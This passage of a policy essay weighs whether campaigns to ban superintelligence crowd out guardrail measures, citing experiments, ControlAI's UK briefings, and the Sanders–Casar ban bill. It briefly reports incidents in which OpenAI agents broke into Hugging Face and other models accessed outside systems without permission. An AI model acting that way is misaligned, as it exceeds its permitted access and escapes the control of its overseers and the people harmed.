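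Other experiments on protest mostly found a similar effect for moderates, but not for the cause as a whole. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people invented newspaper articles about a campaign over university catering in Britain and one against fracking in the United States. In the British experiment, with 485 people, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the American one, with 455, its only effect was to lower support for the radicals. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six further experiments, whose researchers included two from the animal rights study. In these six, extreme protests made people identify less with causes ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. If anti-AI activists began to sabotage data centres, support for audits might rise a little while support for the wider movement fell.

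All this research concerns support for groups rather than laws, and its participants did not hear from opponents. Simpson and colleagues note that a countermovement may deliberately tie moderates to radicals, which could cancel or reverse the benefit. Mowshowitz says roughly this happened to the 2023 pause letter. His account is one person's recollection, but he welcomed the letter at the time, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage.

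In both the carbon tax and protest experiments, the more drastic option did little to reduce support for the milder one. Only the carbon tax experiments tested the reverse, and in those the milder option reduced support for the drastic one. If both results hold for AI, asking whether to build it should reduce support for guardrails less than asking how to build it safely reduces support for a ban. This applies to the public, but legislators, unlike survey respondents, can give only a limited number of bills a hearing.

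### Questions that never come up

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that the most powerful people in politics are those who define the alternatives. For example, if a council debates only whether to build a motorway to the east or the west of a town, those who want a motorway will get one whichever route wins the vote.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz developed the idea two years later. They said that power has a second face, which people use when they keep an issue from coming up for a decision. Their example is a professor who plans to attack a policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. He may fear looking disloyal, expect no one to support him, or think his proposal would fail. A researcher who read only the minutes would find no disagreement and conclude that everyone was content.

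A senator who privately wants to stop frontier development could be in the professor's position, and so could a civil servant who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy and would rather discuss welfare algorithms. Crowding out within institutions is therefore hard to test, because nobody can count the amendments that people decided not to write. But if any silence counts as proof of suppression, the idea can't be refuted. Better evidence would be a draft clause that somebody removed, a group that asked for a seat and didn't get one, or a rule whose scope leaves out an obvious problem.

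Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between people and institutions in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They think Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

### Superintelligence as destiny

AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, makes the most direct claim about agendas. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to what they call "superintelligence as destiny", in which speculation that superintelligence may arrive gradually becomes an assumption that constrains every other policy. People then discuss how to align superintelligence with human values "given that it is coming", instead of which AI systems they want, who should develop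 them and under what constraints.

Loi and colleagues begin their explanation with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. On this view, if extinction would mean the loss of trillions of future lives, even a 1% chance of preventing it outweighs almost anything that affects only people alive today, including violations of their rights. They conclude that work on present harms and work on extinction could help each other in theory, but not while one side uses a method that always ranks its own concern first.

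They also point to funding and political access. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good), has directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022, its fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

These facts show influence, but not that concern about superintelligence displaced other concerns. That would require reason to think that the $336 million would otherwise have gone to people who study biased algorithms, or that Heinrich would have asked different questions with a different adviser. The argument about longtermism also applies to only some of the people who worry about superintelligence. Others, such as Stephen Fry or a parent who signs a petition for her children's sake, don't need to appeal to trillions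 of future people to justify their concern.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give the most systematic reply to the distraction argument. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he is not neutral.) They break the argument into claims that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, shifts public discussion to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each claim, they ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

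Most of the claims fail at the second step. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a much simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives also dominated policy in the tobacco and energy industries, usually by playing down risks. Governments have also acted on other harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

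That last piece of evidence is out of date. California and New York now have laws on frontier AI, so politicians do legislate with future systems in mind. Swoboda and colleagues would probably answer that the deepfake laws still exist. They also accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, a developer who cares most about bias may spend her time cleaning training data, which might do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

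A writer who works in AI governance and is closer to the existential risk camp surveyed the evidence in late 2023. He found that Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after existential risk became news, and that critics who focus on present harms gained followers faster than before. That August, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. It was the foundation's largest grant to the group so far. Ten American foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. He admits that each kind of evidence is weak. All of these numbers could have risen because AI in general had become a bigger subject, and they might have risen more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

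He did find one case that looks like crowding out. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers explained that other international and national processes were better suited to bias and misinformation, and an international summit may reasonably concentrate on dangers that cross borders. Still, the government put one set of risks at the centre of its most visible event on AI and left the others to less visible processes. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords, Britain's upper chamber, has since warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers. The article also criticises both sides of this debate for overlooking the global South, where AI's harms may differ from those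 that worry people in London.

Some critics have changed their minds, including Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for debunking claims about AI. In response to Hoes and Gilardi's article, he said he had been wrong about distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year before it appeared. He also didn't think events had confirmed the worry about political coalitions. He wrote that since the 2023 executive order, the coalitions for AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

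The replies show that governments kept paying attention to bias, fraud and deepfakes, but that doesn't fully answer AlgorithmWatch's concern. Loi and colleagues also worried about crowding out the question of what AI people want and who should decide. A government could pass many laws on present harms without ever asking that. To test their claim, one would have to count how often consultations, hearings and summits offered the public a choice about which systems companies build.

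Their complaint also fits the "how" question much better than it fits talk of superintelligence in general. People who say that superintelligence is coming and we must align it treat its arrival as inevitable, but people who say that nobody should build it treat it as a choice. Loi and colleagues blur this distinction when they cite Yudkowsky's 2023 call to shut AI development down as a pessimistic kind of determinism. He thinks that disaster is inevitable *if* people build superintelligence, which is a reason to let them choose whether to build it. Loi and colleagues also say that a focus on extinction is convenient for AI companies because it doesn't threaten their business, but a ban on frontier training would threaten it.

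A month after AlgorithmWatch published its paper, people who fear superintelligence launched the Statement that makes public support a condition for building it. Their fear thus helped put a democratic question on the agenda. But the question is narrow, because it covers public consent to only one kind of system and leaves the public no say over the AI that employers and police forces already use.

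### What a debate about future AI leaves out

Rules that cover only future systems are a clearer example of how other concerns get dropped. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) discusses the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies that year, which applied only to models more powerful than any that then existed. The companies therefore promised little about the reliability of the products they were already selling. O'Shaughnessy notes that OpenAI had lobbied for a similar scope. When Sam Altman proposed licences to Congress, he also said that they were not for what current models could do. In O'Shaughnessy's account, he brushed off members' questions about privacy and copyright.

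These were all "how" measures, since the White House wanted tests and Altman wanted licences. The choice of which systems to cover left out current products, and somebody who asks how to build AI safely can make that choice as easily as somebody who wants a ban. A testing rule could cover every model on sale, while a ban on superintelligence by definition covers only future systems.

A debate about only a ban could therefore leave out many other issues. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have documented a case. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not superintelligent, so a ban on superintelligence would not have stopped them. Hugging Face needed rules about who pays for the damage, who has to report it and who inspects the test environments. A committee that spends its hearings on the definition of superintelligence and on whether China would cheat may not discuss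 any of those rules.

Legislators might also feel that they had dealt with AI once they voted for a ban. The carbon tax experiments are slightly reassuring, since asking people about the tax first didn't reduce support for the nudge. But considering a second policy takes a survey respondent only a few seconds and may take a legislature a year.

Leaving out licences and audits would hurt the ban as well. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty depends on approval and monitoring for training runs below its limit, and on inspectors who can find chips. If campaigners persuade a government to prohibit superintelligence before anyone has worked out how to license and inspect the systems just short of it, the government will have a law it can't enforce. Bills that combine several policies are one way to keep attention on these details.

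Where people make the decisions matters too. O'Shaughnessy warned that urgent talk of superintelligence turns AI into a national security matter and moves it to bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7. Civil rights groups and poorer countries have no seat in those bodies. His warning is especially awkward for supporters of a ban, who complain that a few companies are deciding for everyone. Most of them think a ban needs an agreement between the United States and China, which governments would usually negotiate in private. The public might get to say whether it wants superintelligence but have no part in deciding what the treaty counts as superintelligence, who inspects the data centres or when the ban ends.

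## What moves lawmakers

Legislators answer to voters, but they also listen to party leaders, lobbyists, donors, staff and the news. A message that raises public support for a pause may therefore have no effect in a legislature. Researchers have tested messages about AI on legislators at least once. The rest of the evidence is a record of what lawmakers signed, proposed or ignored, with no comparison group.

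### Emails to 7,300 offices

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested whether stories about AI get the attention of US state legislators as well as expert information does. Working with an AI think tank, the researchers emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails described only the think tank's background. The emails also differed in whether they emphasised the ethical or the economic side of AI policy. The researchers counted clicks on links to further resources and recorded who registered for a webinar and who attended it.

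Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged (an invented figure), 128 would have engaged after expert information and 134 after a story. With three groups of equal size, chance could easily produce a gap of six offices per thousand, which fits the researchers' conclusion that stories and expertise worked equally well.

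The ethical and economic emails also did equally well. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the researchers' summary, reports that this held across parties. So an advocate can probably get a Republican office to open a link about ethical harm. But neither frame corresponds to the "how" or the "whether" question, since people can give ethical or economic reasons for either.

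Clicking on a link is also weak evidence of how a legislator would vote. A legislator who wants to attract AI companies to his state has as much reason to attend a webinar as one who wants to regulate them, and in many offices a staff member may have clicked the link. Engagement was higher in more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy. Schiff and Schiff ran the study in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, so the same emails might attract less interest now that most legislators have heard a lot about AI.

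Legislators may respond differently when an argument reaches them through the public. Another research project compared how the public and federal policymakers framed AI over time. The public tended to pay attention to AI before policymakers did. However, the public influenced policymakers on AI's ethical implications only when it was discussing economic matters. This gives some support to campaigners who start with jobs, but tracking which messages came first can't rule out that the same news prompted both groups.

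A better test would send half of the offices a message about how to build AI safely and the other half a message about whether to build it, then compare how many in each group cosponsored a bill. Researchers have used cosponsorship and social media posts as outcomes in other lobbying experiments, and both commit a legislator publicly. The effect might well be small, since two earlier lobbying studies found that policy expertise by itself did not reliably change what legislators did.

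### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI has briefed politicians frankly about the risk of extinction from AI. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 first briefings, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. About 42% of the sample were members of the House of Commons, 35% sat in the House of Lords, and 22% belonged to the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI's staff asked parliamentarians to sign a public statement.

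By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They included 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI got these signatures from more than 160 meetings, or nearly four signatures for every five meetings. It got them almost entirely by contacting people who had not approached it first.

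That success rate covers only people who agreed to a meeting. A politician who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can ignore the email without being counted as a refusal. About 46 of the 650 members of the Commons signed, or 7%. The briefings' true persuasive effect could be anywhere between these two rates, because some signatories may have been worried before the meeting, and some of the other 93% may never have heard the argument. To measure the effect, ControlAI would have to choose at random whom to invite, then compare everyone it invited, including those who never replied, with everyone it didn't.

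ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* mentions extinction and warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, but it asks the government to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A politician who wants to regulate how these systems are built could sign it without supporting a ban. The signatures therefore support Soares's claim that politicians will listen to frank talk about extinction, but they are little evidence of whether politicians would stop anyone from building superintelligence.

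The warning of extinction did not have to persuade lawmakers by itself. In ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, a campaigner describes showing parliamentarians the well-known signatories of the 2023 extinction statement. He explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, points out the chief executives of the AI companies, and watches the politician scan the page. Some politicians remark that even Bill Gates signed it. They might have responded almost as well to those names if the statement had been about something milder.

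The campaign has also used other messages. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who is leading the campaign for ControlAI, complained to Fortune (2026) that Britain relies completely on American and Chinese models. She wants AI at the top of the agenda so that the country can keep "even a tiny stake in AI development". Both colleagues who want more British AI and those who want much less AI from any country could agree with her.

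The campaign has gone beyond collecting signatures. The Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, and members of several parties backed an amendment in the Commons. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and beyond. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them. Parliamentarians who signed the statement have not promised to support Sobel's bill.

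### The Sanders and Casar bill

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has asked whether superintelligence should be built. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes him asking whether people really want to develop a superintelligence that could act independently of human control, and he doesn't think they do. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

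He and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The bill has several parts:

- Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence.
- Development of advanced AI pauses until a new regulator has written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Landes reports that the pause covers systems trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations.
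- The regulator is a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with scientists to advise it. Companies send it their plans before they develop a system and need its approval before they deploy one.
- AI may not have certain "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions.
- People who break the law face up to 20 years in prison. Companies face a "corporate death penalty", which forces them to dissolve.
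- The United States seeks agreements with other countries to ban superintelligence everywhere.

The list draws on the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, and on Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the prison sentences apply to certain company decision-makers, and to unaffiliated individuals, who recklessly violate the law.

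The bill would ban superintelligence and set rules for how less advanced AI is built. Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, it sets no condition for lifting the ban. Even if scientists and the public agreed that superintelligence was safe, Congress would have to pass another law to allow it. Signatories of the Statement who want superintelligence to be built eventually might therefore oppose the bill.

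The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, seem to have narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The later press release covers AI that *exceeds* human performance across most domains. Both also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. The difference matters because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the earlier wording might have banned a product already on its way to customers.

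The bill's pause has a clearer boundary. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a stricter limit than the bill's. DeepSeek-R1 would exceed the treaty's limit but not the bill's.

The bill's rules on precursors to superintelligence could affect companies sooner than its ban on superintelligence. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that Casar says the bill prohibits "AI building AI", and Amodei thinks AI has already begun to help build AI. So even a legislator who considers superintelligence science fiction would be voting on how companies operate today.

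Casar also promised that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". He probably had to, because the day before, Trump had told the United Nations that he would call AI "super intelligence" from now on, since "artificial" makes it sound fake. If that name catches on, a bill to ban superintelligence will sound like a bill to ban AI. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes Trump as unaware that the word already had a narrower meaning, but the confusion would help the bill's opponents whether or not he intended it.

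The bill was still in committee in November 2026. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes before January 2027, Sanders and Casar will have to introduce it again.

### Guardrail bills and the White House accord

Other lawmakers responded to the same warnings with guardrails. The table sets their proposals beside the bans and the White House's own measures.

| Measure | Who is behind it | What it asks for | Legal force |
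|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | A ban, a pause and a new department | Binding if it passes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Developers must be able to shut down their most powerful models | Binding if it passes |
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat), Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Independent audits, and government power to step in when a model poses catastrophic risk | Binding if it passes |
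| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Sobel (Labour) | Preventing the development of superintelligence | Binding if it passes |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Trump | Companies share models with the government before release | Voluntary for companies |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Trump and six companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |

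The accord is almost the opposite of the Sanders and Casar bill. Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord's measures are all guardrails. A company that ignored its outside auditor would not break a law, though it would embarrass itself and might displease the president. Under the bill, a company that kept training during the pause could lose its right to exist.

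Both American guardrail bills in the table, which use the "how" frame, have a sponsor from each party, while neither of the two lawmakers who introduced the ban is a Republican. This fits the argument that guardrails are easier to pass, but the ban's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, are leading progressives, and Republicans might avoid their bill whatever it contained. Congress had not passed either guardrail bill when Sanders and Casar introduced theirs, and the Los Angeles Times notes that lawmakers had struggled to agree on much less sweeping rules.

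Supporters of guardrails also talk about catastrophe. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, defines "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and the organisations that would independently verify what developers do, all in its first section.

Some supporters of guardrails may decline to endorse the proposed ban while still using the attention it attracts. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the ban's two sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable deal with China.

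### Data centres on the ballot

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, then called on Congress to pause advanced AI, regulate the industry and ban superintelligence. According to Landes, communities also voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres, and about 33 restrictive ones passed.

Those local votes are real political behaviour, which makes them better evidence than a poll about a hypothetical law. But voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day can vote against a data centre down the road for the same reasons she would oppose a factory there. If the data centre is blocked, the company may build it in the next county and train the same model.

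The 45 measures also aren't a representative sample of the country. People usually get a measure onto the ballot where the opposition is already organised, so a high success rate is unsurprising. None of this shows that voters would reject a ban, because they weren't asked about one.

The change of control in Congress is even harder to interpret, because voters chose between candidates who disagreed about many subjects. In the September poll that Gold reported, AI ranked last of 13 issues, which suggests it decided few votes. To connect the result with AI policy, exit pollsters would have to ask voters whether AI affected their choice and, separately, what they wanted the government to do about it.

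Backing a popular bill can lose a politician votes if the issue is more salient to the bill's opponents than to its supporters. Suppose a district has 1,000 voters who divide as respondents did in the Data for Progress poll on the bill, with 680 in favour and 250 against. If 2% of the supporters and 8% of the opponents would change their vote over this issue, a representative who backs the bill gains about 14 votes and loses 20, even though more than two-thirds of her district agrees with her. If the share of supporters who care that much rises to 4%, she gains about 27 votes and still loses 20, although nobody has changed their mind about the bill.

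The percentages of voters who would switch are invented, but the percentage among opponents could easily be higher in a district where many people build data centres or work for an AI company. Campaigners who hope that everyday worries will create "policy demand" are trying to raise the percentage among supporters.

### Incidents, money, party and China

The attack on Hugging Face is a simpler explanation for much of the legislation than any choice of frame. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders' office justified his proposed ban by citing incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained access to outside systems without permission. The same month, ten House members from both parties cited escaped AI agents when they urged their leaders to speed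 up pending bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

But the incidents can't explain why lawmakers chose remedies as different as a shutdown rule, an audit rule and a ban in the same summer. Their earlier opinions probably explain part of the difference. On 25 March, months before the attack became public, Sanders had introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress protected the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Congress, 2026). He already wanted a halt, and the incidents gave him a better argument for one. Frames may have the most influence on legislators who have no earlier position and are looking for a way to respond to an alarming story.

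Lobbying money is another possible explanation, especially for inaction. Other candidates have probably noticed that the AI industry targeted Bores. Yet the industry isn't united. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. On the day its sponsors introduced it, the chief executives of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down. Trump was resisting rules that Amodei, Altman and Musk had asked for. If companies simply bought the policies they request in public, Congress would probably have passed some by then. But companies may lobby for something different in private, and they can easily praise global rules while opposing a particular national bill.

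The timing of the Sanders and Casar bill is consistent with seeking party advantage. The sponsors introduced it six weeks before the midterms and wanted it to be a top priority if Democrats won. Possible 2028 presidential candidates were also publishing AI plans that month. The proposals may still be sincere, but these motives give Republicans a reason to oppose a ban that many of their own voters support. *How new issues become polarized*, which surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, notes that early American AI policy appeared bipartisan and raises the question of whether that will last. A ban could lose support simply because voters associate it with one party, however its advocates word it.

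Opponents of a pause answer the question of whether AI should be built most directly by pointing to competition with China. Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and that America would keep its lead. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department to reach one. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked only for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

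Either kind of agreement would probably need Republican votes. The Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and overriding a presidential veto of the bill would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats could pass a popular ban with their new majorities, but they would still need many Republican votes to override a veto from the Republican president, who has promised to "encourage" superintelligence.
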